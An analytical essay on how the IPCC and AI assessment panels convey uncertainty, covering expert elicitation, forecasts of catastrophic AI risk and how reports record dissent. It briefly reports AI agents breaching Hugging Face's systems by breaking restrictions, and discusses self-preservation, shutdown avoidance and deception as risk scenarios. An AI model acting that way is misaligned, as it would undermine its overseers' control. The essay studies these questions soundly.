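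To limit how far a single outlier could stretch the range, the IPCC produced two ranges. The medium-confidence range used two projects that each combined results from many ice-sheet models. The low-confidence range also included Bamber and colleagues' 2019 elicitation of ice-sheet experts and DeConto and Pollard's revised Antarctic model, in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight once the floating ice in front of them has gone. The IPCC judged the evidence for this process limited and the agreement low. It called the medium-confidence range "likely" and assigned no likelihood to the low-confidence range.

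Separate ranges are especially useful when methods conflict. For the year 2300, the ice-cliff model projected a sea-level rise of 9.5 to 16.2 metres under very high emissions, while the other methods projected 1.7 to 6.3 metres. Averaging the midpoints would give about 8 metres, which is outside both ranges.

The summary's graph can still mislead readers. A dashed line shows the top of the low-confidence range as a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline". Kopp and colleagues explain that the IPCC's definition of such outcomes includes those whose probability is "not well known". A reader who has not seen the definition will naturally think the IPCC knows the probability is low. The line is also not a worst case, because the most pessimistic method gives about a one in six chance of a higher rise under those emissions.

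"Cannot be ruled out" is even vaguer, since it is true of an outcome with a 15% chance and of one with a 0.01% chance. In 2007, the IPCC wrote that a climate sensitivity above 4.5°C "cannot be excluded". Some of its authors thought such values very unlikely, and others thought that nobody could pin down the probability. Both groups could accept the wording, and readers did not learn of the disagreement.

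The low-confidence projections also cover only a low-emission scenario and a very high-emission one, because there was too little research on scenarios in between. Current policies lead to emissions in that middle range. The poorly understood processes add relatively little under low emissions, but nobody knows how high emissions must be before they become important.

### Asking experts one at a time

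The IPCC's authors did not conduct the elicitation themselves. *Evaluation, characterization, and communication of uncertainty by the intergovernmental panel* (Yohe and Oppenheimer, 2011) describes unwritten rules that discouraged them from doing so. Authors were to avoid subjective judgement where possible, do no original research and reach their findings through informal discussion instead of formal methods. Yohe and Oppenheimer thought it impossible to follow all these rules at once, because the literature has gaps that only judgement can fill, and they wanted authors to report extreme outcomes even when the literature called them only "not implausible". By 2021, IPCC authors could cite an elicitation that others had published.

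Bamber's team questioned its 22 specialists at workshops in the United States and Britain. The experts estimated how snowfall, melting and the flow of ice into the sea would change the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets at given levels of warming. The pooled median for the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 was 51 centimetres at 5°C of warming, with a 5% chance of more than 178 centimetres. At 2°C, the median was 26 centimetres, with a 5% chance of more than 81.

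The experts also judged how likely these changes were to occur together, which strongly affects the probability of extreme outcomes. With a 5% chance of extreme loss for each of three ice sheets, the chance of all three is 1 in 8,000 if the losses are independent, but 1 in 20 if the same conditions would trigger all of them.

Bamber's team weighted the experts by a method that one of its members, Roger Cooke, had developed. Before the main questions, each expert answers test questions from the field whose answers the organisers already know. For each, the expert gives a median and a range with a 5% chance of the truth falling below it and a 5% chance of it falling above. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert should find 5% of the true values below the range, 45% in its lower part, 45% in its upper part and 5% above it. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are these expected shares, *s*₁ to *s*₄ are the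 actual ones and *N* is the number of questions, the size of the mismatch is

2*N* × [*s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)].

A chi-squared test with three degrees of freedom converts this into a calibration score, which is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration score is below a chosen threshold get no weight.

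Suppose three engineers each answer ten test questions. B gives very narrow ranges and C very wide ones, and no threshold applies.

| | True values below / lower part / upper part / above | Calibration | Information | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | 1 / 4 / 5 / 0 | 0.68 | 1 | 71% |
| Engineer B | 2 / 2 / 2 / 4 | 0.001 | 2 | 0.3% |
| Engineer C | 0 / 5 / 5 / 0 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 29% |

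B gets almost no weight despite giving precise ranges, because six of the ten true values fell outside them. If A then puts the chance of a dam failing at 5%, B at 0.1% and C at 15%, the plain average is 6.7% and the weighted average is about 7.9%. Weighting raises the estimate here because B, the overconfident engineer, also gave the lowest probability. If B had given the highest, weighting would have lowered the estimate.

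In the example, C's ranges were too wide, but ten test questions are too few to establish that, so C keeps more than a quarter of the weight and supplies over half of the final estimate. The test questions also have to be about things already measured, and an expert who knows how much ice Greenland lost last year may be no better than a colleague at judging whether ice cliffs will collapse in 2090.

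### Whether planners use the high figures

Kopp and colleagues say the 2021 approach will have succeeded if regional assessments interpret the likely range correctly and consider outcomes well above it. They do not predict whether this will happen. Several of them helped write the 2021 chapter, and Kopp and Oppenheimer also worked on Bamber's study, so independent researchers would be better placed to judge whether the approach has succeeded.

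Earlier evidence suggests that most planners ignore low-probability outcomes. In a study published in 2023, Daniella Hirschfeld and colleagues surveyed 253 coastal planners and other practitioners in 49 countries. Among locations with projections in a standard form, 53% used a single projection for planning, and only 13% included an unlikely high-end scenario. Many of these plans probably predated the 2021 report, so the survey is more useful as a baseline than as a test of the new format.

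Planners use high figures when official guidance specifies which decisions the figures are for. In 2018, California recommended the top of the likely range for projects that could tolerate some risk, and an extreme scenario for those that could tolerate almost none. An IPCC special report gave similar advice in 2019. Planners can use the likely range for a car park that floods occasionally, but the owners of a power station should also consider outcomes above it.

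Publishing a high figure invites cherry-picking. A campaigner can quote 2 metres without mentioning low confidence or very high emissions, and an opponent can quote "low confidence" as if it meant "low probability". A sea-level assessment for Maryland moved its less certain projections into the text, out of concern that readers would miss the difference in confidence if both sets were in tables. But selective quotation also happens when the high figure is left out, as it did with the 59 centimetres from 2007. Publishing a high figure also doesn't always lead to more alarming plans. A US government task force used 2.5 metres by 2100 as its highest scenario in 2017, but lowered it to 2 metres in 2022 on the basis of the IPCC's new assessment.

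The 2021 report also showed when the sea might reach various heights, from half a metre to 2 metres, with and without the low-confidence processes. This format makes planning depend less on choosing one number. A town can build a wall that is easy to raise and decide in advance what observations would lead it to do so. The format is less help to a council that can't act in stages, such as one that has to choose a site for a power station now.

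The IPCC does not seem to have decided how its seventh assessment will present low-probability outcomes. Governments agreed on the outlines in Hangzhou in February 2025, according to the IPCC. The volume on climate science will have a chapter on abrupt changes, tipping points and low-likelihood, high-impact events, which should make them harder to overlook. But no chapter covers only sea level, and dividing that subject among several chapters made the uncertainty harder to handle in 2007.

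The language used to describe uncertainty may change too. One aim of the February 2026 workshop on assessment methods was to recommend how systematic reviews could strengthen the treatment of uncertainty. Skea and colleagues' workshop briefing, which the IPCC has not endorsed, still cites the 2010 guidance for the confidence scale.

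## What experts disagree about on catastrophic AI risk

Two engineers who disagree about a dam can usually agree on what would settle the question, such as a survey of its foundations. In a "deep disagreement", a term the philosopher Robert Fogelin introduced in 1985, they still disagree after sharing all the evidence, because they differ on background assumptions, methods or what counts as evidence. One might trust only the record of similar dams, while the other trusts a calculation of how this dam could fail. An assessment panel on AI needs to know which kind of disagreement it has, because discussion can resolve an ordinary one but probably not a deep one.

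### Three rounds with 272 experts

In a Delphi study, experts answer questions separately, see each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and can then change their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, held between September and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each risk on which they claimed expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that it might cause by 2030.

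The experts largely agreed on who was most exposed (AI users and the public) and who was most responsible for prevention (general-purpose AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies). The researchers counted a rating as consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% were exactly on it. Of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% met this standard, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

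On catastrophic harm, the experts still "diverge sharply", according to Saeri and colleagues. The average chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 was 21.5% if companies and governments added no precautions, and 12% if they took pragmatic ones. The first figure has a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%, which a hasty reader could mistake for the range of expert opinion. It shows only how precisely the study measured the average. But it also allows a rough estimate of how much individual answers varied. About 120 experts claimed expertise in this risk, so the standard deviation of their answers was roughly

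(26.4 − 16.9) / 3.92 × √120 ≈ 27 percentage points,

or a little less if some of them dropped out. Answers would vary about this much if three-quarters of the experts said 7% and one-quarter said 65%. The average of 21.5% would then describe nobody's view.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events over a few months or years. In May and June 2026, it asked how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of all people die within five years, a much worse event than the Delphi study had asked about. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant,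 while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

Experts therefore disagree about the danger partly because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Suppose two experts accept both of these figures, but one is 90% sure of slow progress and the other is 90% sure of rapid progress. The first should put the overall risk at 2.8% and the second at 9.2%. Disagreement about speed alone cannot explain why other experts put the risk at 0.1% or 50%.

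Medians also hide the spread among the panel's members. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, separated two sources of variation in the experts' forecasts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' central estimates.

If the panelists all agreed, the second term would be zero. Each term accounted for roughly half the total across all the study's questions, most of which were not about catastrophes.

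Most panel members have not changed their minds much about how important AI will be by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, using a scale on which electricity scores 8 and the rise of humans scores 10. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the groups. But 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, and 11% moved down by more than a point.

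### The tournament and the collaboration

Superforecasters used to be clearly less worried than AI experts. From June to October 2022, the institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The median superforecaster ended with a 0.38% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert with 3%, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). For any AI-caused catastrophe, including extinction, Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives medians of 2.1% and 12%. Longterm Wiki's summary of the results notes that few participants changed their views, even though the tournament rewarded persuasion.

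In April and May 2023, the institute tried a more intensive approach with 22 people. Eleven were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and eleven were experts worried about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31. At the start, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe (extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) by 2100 was 0.10%, and the worried group's was 25%. At the end, the estimates were 0.12% and 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap. Some of the change in the worried group had little to do with the discussions, since three of the six who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had started giving AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

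The two groups also searched for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the main question. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to narrow a typical pair's gap on the main question only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

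A little arithmetic shows why good cruxes are so rare. Suppose a worried expert at 25% and a sceptic at 1% both think there is a 20% chance that the testers will say yes. A yes would raise the expert to 45% and the sceptic to 4.2%, and a no would lower them to 20% and 0.2%. The expected gap after the answer is

0.2 × 40.8 + 0.8 × 19.8 = 24 points,

exactly what it was before. An answer can be expected to narrow the gap only if the two people also disagree about what the answer will be. People who expect much the same from the next few years but draw different conclusions about the century therefore have little to test soon.

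The groups were closer on longer-term questions. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% that AI would cause severe harm within the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low wellbeing, and the worried group gave 40%. They apparently disagreed more about the timing and extent of the harm than about whether AI could cause it.

### What the arguments turn on

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in public arguments. They used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI in 493 episodes from 2018 to March 2026. On existential risk, they compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones and identified the root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled the others.

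| Type of premise | Example of a disputed question | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | Can well-behaved AI systems make a catastrophic failure recoverable? | 29% | 40% |
| Forecast | Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? | 11% | 26% |
| Fact | Does the history of countermeasures apply to disasters that allow no second chance? | 39% | 19% |
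| Value | Should distant dangers take priority over present harms? | 17% | 11% |
| Definition | Would humanity still be in control if it always followed an AI's advice? | about 5% | about 4% |

The first three questions come from a comparison of Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who considers the catastrophic risks overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligent AI indefinitely. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and people to develop countermeasures along the way, as they have with other technologies. Yampolskiy answers that a single uncontrolled failure could be final, and that permanent safety would require bug-free software for a century or more.

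The podcast's host chose the speakers, and most of the pairs never debated each other. But the conclusion that values play a small part agrees with the 2023 collaboration, where several sceptics considered even a 1% risk of catastrophe high. Values seem to matter more when people discuss what to do. In the Delphi study, for example, experts disagreed about whether companies that supply computing power should be held responsible for harm done with it, a question that no measurement can settle.

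Definitions may matter more than the table suggests, because forecasters who use the same word for different events can give different probabilities without disagreeing. In the Delphi study, "catastrophe" can mean more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. When the institute's 2026 panel considered a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median superforecaster gave it a higher probability (70%) than the median expert did (62%), reversing the usual order.

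The five categories do not include disagreements about standards of evidence. Koçak and colleagues classify the question about past countermeasures as factual, but LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree on every event in the history of technology and still disagree about whether that history is a guide to superintelligence. The 2023 collaboration found this kind of difference between its two groups. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

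Such arguments can turn moderate differences into enormous ones. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), argued for the danger in six steps. By 2070, people will be able to build AI systems that plan and act strategically; they will have strong incentives to do so; safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look useful; some of the unsafe ones will seek power; they will end up disempowering humanity; and this will be a catastrophe. Carlsmith's original estimate multiplied a probability for each step, given the earlier ones:

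0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%.

Someone who gives each of the six steps a 90% probability gets an overall probability of 53%, while someone who gives each step 50% gets 1.6%. Carlsmith warns that multiplying can make the risk look too small, because people struggle to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened, and because a catastrophe could occur without all six. A sceptic worries instead that a plausible story makes each step seem more likely than it is.

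Other researchers object to being asked for a number at all. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted answering one of the large surveys, complained that its questions about extinction did not specify a mechanism. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he calls this "baseless speculation". Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies that even rough guesses are informative because many people had assumed that nobody working in AI was worried.

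The disagreement between the two groups in the 2023 collaboration was largely deep. They shared their evidence for weeks and understood each other, but hardly changed their views. They differed in their starting assumptions and in how far they trusted a long argument. They also disagreed about how soon AI will far surpass human abilities, a question that events will eventually settle. It is harder to say how deep the disagreement is in the rest of the field, because many AI researchers may never have considered the arguments.

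### Familiarity with the arguments

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe), Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who work on or study AI, about a tenth of those invited. Their beliefs formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that someone could always switch it off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. But the clusters overlap. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

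The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. One of these ideas is instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation. According to the abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of it, but in the detailed results 37% knew at least a little about it, and the other 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Field suggests starting by explaining the basic concepts.

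People who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, so their worry could just as easily explain their knowledge of its vocabulary as the other way round. Safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme. Knowing the vocabulary may reflect which community someone belongs to more than how well they have weighed the arguments.

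A much larger survey also casts doubt on ignorance as an explanation. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. In a later FAQ on the survey's methods, Grace reports that the median was also 5% among people who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. If unfamiliarity made researchers complacent, that group's estimate should have been lower.

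An experiment could separate the two explanations. Field asked each participant to read one of four randomly assigned passages and then rate the statements again, but fewer than 30 people read each passage, so only a large effect would be clear.

### Positions in 2026

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sorts expectations about AI into three main views. Some think whoever builds sufficiently advanced AI first will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Others expect humanity to lose control of it and probably die out. A third group expects AI to automate much of today's work without ending civilisation or changing it fundamentally.

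Those who fear a loss of control differ widely on its probability. Yampolskiy has put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, at 50%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, October 2026) cites two other high estimates in its notes. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If someone agreed with Williams but thought a slowdown had a 50% chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10%, their overall estimate would be 40%.

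People with lower estimates of the risk may still want drastic action, and people with similar estimates may disagree about what to do. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, spoke in 2023 of a 20% probability of catastrophe. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given a 10% to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilisation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes both in support of a halt to the AI race, and says a halt would need every relevant company and government to take part. It also claims a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI poses a significant catastrophic threat. It cites a survey in which 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, which means that 62% gave a lower chance.

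Many critics make no forecast. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru has questioned how much attention existential risk deserves while AI is already harming people. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds plenty of such criticism in the media but hardly any scholarly work that develops it systematically. A panel that relies on published papers could therefore give these critics too little weight.

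Progress in AI has changed some minds. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10% within about a year. But expecting faster progress does not always make people more pessimistic. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues, researchers' forecasts of human-level AI moved 13 to 48 years closer, depending on the question, while the average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

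### Who counts as an expert

The spread depends heavily on whom researchers ask.

| Who answered | What they forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the 2023 collaboration | AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | AI-caused extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | AI-caused extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers in 2023 | AI-caused extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | 5% |
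| Worried experts in the 2023 collaboration | AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| 59 attendees of a 2026 summit on existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | AI-caused extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | 40–60% |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap between the Harvard audience's answers and the AI researchers' partly to self-selection, since people who attend such an event are probably already interested in the danger. Slightly different wording of the question and more than two years of progress in AI may also have contributed.

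Experts also choose their subjects, and people who think AI is harmless seldom make a career of preventing AI catastrophes. Carlsmith admits that the people he discusses these issues with most are "heavily" selected for concern. The effective altruism movement has long promoted work on AI risk, and 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The Delphi study let people nominate themselves and rate the risks they specialised in.

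Grace's survey is probably more representative of AI researchers in general. Her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, did not mention risk in the invitation, and got answers from 15%. But skill at building AI systems does not make someone good at predicting how those systems will affect society.

A government can decide a panel's answer in advance by choosing its members, even if all of them are qualified. If 18 of 20 members thought like the worried group in the 2023 collaboration and two thought like the sceptics, the panel's average risk estimate would be about 18%. If the proportions were reversed, it would be about 2%.

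Choosing people by their forecasting record would be fairer, but records on AI are short and neither side has a better one yet. In spring 2026, the institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. An Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. Most of the short-term questions from the 2023 collaboration will have answers by 2030, but someone who predicts those correctly could still be wrong about 2100.

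## How AI assessment reports have treated disagreement

A panel can tell governments which experts disagree, and about what, without settling how dangerous AI is. The International AI Safety Report has had rules for dissent from the start. The UN's panel has a mandate to document disagreement, but it had not explained how by the time its first report came out.

### Who may dissent from the International AI Safety Report

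The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the first rules for handling disagreement, three months after the Bletchley summit. It required writers to state where experts agree, acknowledge "where and why" the wider field disagrees, and present the debate objectively.

Separate rules covered disagreement within the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments and the UN. The chair and the secretariat had to seek consensus among panel members, and if meetings did not produce it, the chair decided. Members then saw a near-final version, and any who still disagreed could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

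Unlike a government at the IPCC, a dissenting nominee on the panel could not block anything, but could always add a note to the report. The process was closest to EFSA's, except that the chair decided instead of a majority. The chair also had the final say on the scope, the writers and the wording, so the notes were the main protection against a chair who ignored the panel.

The rules let only the nominees add notes, so the scientists who drafted and advised on the text could not. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim version published that May, lists 16 writers and 26 senior advisers. The advisers included Stuart Russell, who has long warned that people could lose control of advanced AI, and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks people can manage AI much as they have managed other technologies. Readers would have learned a good deal about the disagreement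 from a note by each.

The government wrote these rules for the interim and final versions of the first report, and wanted them reviewed before any later reports. The basic arrangement was still in place for the 2026 edition.

### One dissenter out of 75

Page 86 of the interim report, headed "Differing views", has two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. In the first, he objected that the tone was excessively negative. He said readers might conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken the report's influence on policymakers. In the second, he asked future editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education, democracy and the supply of information, and to consider regulation alongside technical solutions. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

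These are reasonable complaints about tone and scope, but Seoighe does not dispute any particular finding. EFSA would have required a dissenter to identify the disputed passage and give supporting arguments. The page summarises Seoighe's views in the third person and includes no reply from the chair.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* states in its conclusion that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", yet only one of the 75 had a view noted. It is unclear why the others were silent. Most were not entitled to a note, and the nominees, who were, may have found the text loose enough to accept. Time was also short, since the chair, Yoshua Bengio, described the work as "extremely rapid". A disclaimer adds that the report does not represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government, so no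 named person has to defend its answers to the disputed questions.

Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 edition seems to have a similar page. The United States, which had a nominee on the 2024 panel, declined to back the 2026 edition, but the report does not give its reasons. Like a resignation, withholding support shows that somebody is unhappy without identifying a disputed finding.

### The same sentence in three editions

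All three editions describe what experts think about the chance of humanity losing control of AI, and the wording has changed only slightly.

| Edition | Some experts consider loss of control | Other experts consider it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Implausible | Likely, or of low likelihood but severe enough to deserve consideration |
| January 2025 | Implausible | Likely, or of modest likelihood but severe enough to warrant attention |
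| February 2026 | Implausible | Likely enough to merit attention, given how severe it could be |

The 2025 wording, quoted in e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, replaced "low" with "modest". Readers could not tell whether experts had become more worried, the authors had consulted different experts, or an editor had preferred another word. The 2026 wording merged two groups. Someone who thinks a loss of control is likely and someone who gives it a 2% chance may both want governments to pay attention, but they would probably support very different precautions.

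The sentence does not specify, in any of the editions, how many experts hold each view, who they are or why they hold it. Suppose that out of 100 experts, 95 put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and five put it at 30%. The average is about 1.6%. If five put it at 0.1% and 95 put it at 30%, the average is about 28.5%. "Some experts consider it implausible and others consider it likely" fairly describes both cases.

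In the foreword to the interim report, Bengio wrote that "dissecting these differences" would help governments make informed policy. The sentence reports the differences without dissecting them. The 2024 edition did at least explain that the disagreement was hard to resolve because researchers had no agreed method of judging the likelihood. That is close to the definition of a deep disagreement, and an official who knew this would not expect another year of research to settle it.

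The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) added forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios, drawn from OECD work, for how capable AI might be in 2030 if progress slows, continues at its current rate or accelerates. These help readers see that two experts may disagree because they are imagining quite different technologies. But the scenarios only describe AI's capabilities and don't give a probability of losing control in each case. A survey by the institute a few months later asked about that risk under slow and rapid progress.

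### The UN panel's first report

Before the UN panel published its first report in July 2026, its members apparently argued about whether to mention loss of control at all. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a set of slides for former presidents of the General Assembly, reproduces comments attributed to Bengio, who co-chairs the panel. This is a second-hand account from one side of the argument. According to it, the members worried much more about current harms, inequality and human rights, and there was "pushback" against more hypothetical dangers from ordinary academics as well as members with links to industry. The report would mention deception by AI systems, but not the loss of control that might follow.

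In its report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that the risk of losing control of AI systems "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot manage this risk adequately. The panel did not mention that some experts consider the danger implausible, or that any of its members had wanted to leave the subject out.

The only sign of dissent in the report is its disclaimer about "broad consensus". The panel calls the agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous". Because the disclaimer covers the whole report, readers can't tell whether members disagreed about loss of control, AI in farming, or something else.

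If Bengio's reported comments are accurate, the members reached agreement in this case by keeping the extreme outcome and leaving out the doubts about it. The worried members may have persuaded the others, or the two sides may have agreed to include the danger without a probability, and the text would be the same either way.

The panel handled disagreement about the economy much better. It reported that forecasts "span an order of magnitude" and gave examples:

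- Cautious forecasters expect AI to add less than 1% to productivity over ten years.
- Others expect the economy to be 5% to 7% larger over the same period than it would otherwise have been.
- In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply.

These figures measure different things, so they exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. But the panel explained that the forecasts rest on different assumptions about how quickly businesses will adopt AI and how much new work it will create. It cited a survey in which most of the disagreement was among people considering the same scenario for AI progress, so they disagreed about how the labour market would respond rather than how fast AI would advance.

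The panel presented conflicting results on jobs together. In American occupations exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The panel thought different institutions could explain the contrast. The American figure covers only young workers, which might also explain part of it. Readers can see this because the panel gave the details.

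The panel could have treated loss of control in a similar way. There are fewer models to compare, but several surveys had already shown how widely experts differ. The panel also left the subject out of its list of areas where it could not yet draw confident conclusions, which includes the effects of AI on productivity, the environment, and the misuse of chemistry and biology. Although the panel offered these only as examples, an official could easily conclude that the evidence on losing control of AI is firmer than the evidence on its water consumption.

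### The critics' proposals

A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had presented a "smoothed broad consensus" despite its mandate to document disagreement. They thought that forty experts from different disciplines and regions were bound to disagree, and that showing their disagreement was much of the reason to have a panel.

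They proposed that the panel publish its method, including what counts as consensus and what happens to minority positions. They also proposed that it release meeting summaries, records of its deliberations and its responses to outside experts, and that where members disagree, it present the competing views with the basis for each, using standard terms to show how strong the evidence is.

The last of these would be the easiest to adopt, since the panel had already done most of it for economic forecasts. Releasing records of deliberations is riskier, because members may be less willing to voice tentative doubts or change their minds if everyone can read what they said. The panel could avoid this by publishing drafts, comments and responses, as the IPCC does, while keeping its discussions private.

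Tucker and colleagues made two more proposals to governments and the UN. One was to publish members' declarations of interests and have a standing committee enforce rules on conflicts. The other was to pool funding and clearly separate the panel from the UN office that runs its secretariat. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI already requires members to disclose their interests, but its FAQ includes no commitment to publish them. Critics had asked whether governments can filter the panel's findings. According to the FAQ, the findings need no UN approval.

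Some of the criticism was less convincing. Tucker and colleagues objected that catastrophic risk had received too much prominence and existing harms "much thinner treatment". But most of the report is about topics such as languages, children, elections, health and jobs, and loss of control takes up only a few paragraphs. If Bengio's reported comments are right, many members shared the critics' priorities. Tucker and colleagues also misquoted the disclaimer as saying that no member endorses every point. The panel wrote only that it did not expect any member to do so, so some may.

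### What an incident shows and what might follow

The next publication from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI met part of the request to make disagreement visible. Its September brief on the AI agents that breached Hugging Face's systems, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, separated what had happened from what more capable systems might do. In the summary, the panel says it did not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, and warns that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones.

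The separation is useful because the incident is much better evidence for some claims than for others. It shows directly that AI agents can break restrictions while pursuing a goal, and that a leading company's safeguards can fail. It is much weaker evidence about whether a future system could resist every attempt to stop it, since people did stop this one.

Such an incident may not even bring the two sides closer together. Suppose a worried expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 1%. Both think that an incident like this was certain to happen if the danger is real, and had a 50% chance of happening anyway through ordinary carelessness. By Bayes' rule, the worried expert should move to

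0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 33%,

and the sceptic to

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5) ≈ 2%.

Both are more worried than before, but the gap between them has grown from 19 percentage points to 31.

Unlike the July report, the brief acknowledges the disagreement. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) quotes the brief's statement that some experts find outcomes such as human extinction plausible while others dismiss them as "highly unlikely". The panel added that no reliable estimate of the likelihood exists. This is an improvement, though it has the same weakness as the sentence in the International AI Safety Report. The panel's judgement is fair, but it could leave readers unaware that many experts have given estimates and that these differ enormously.

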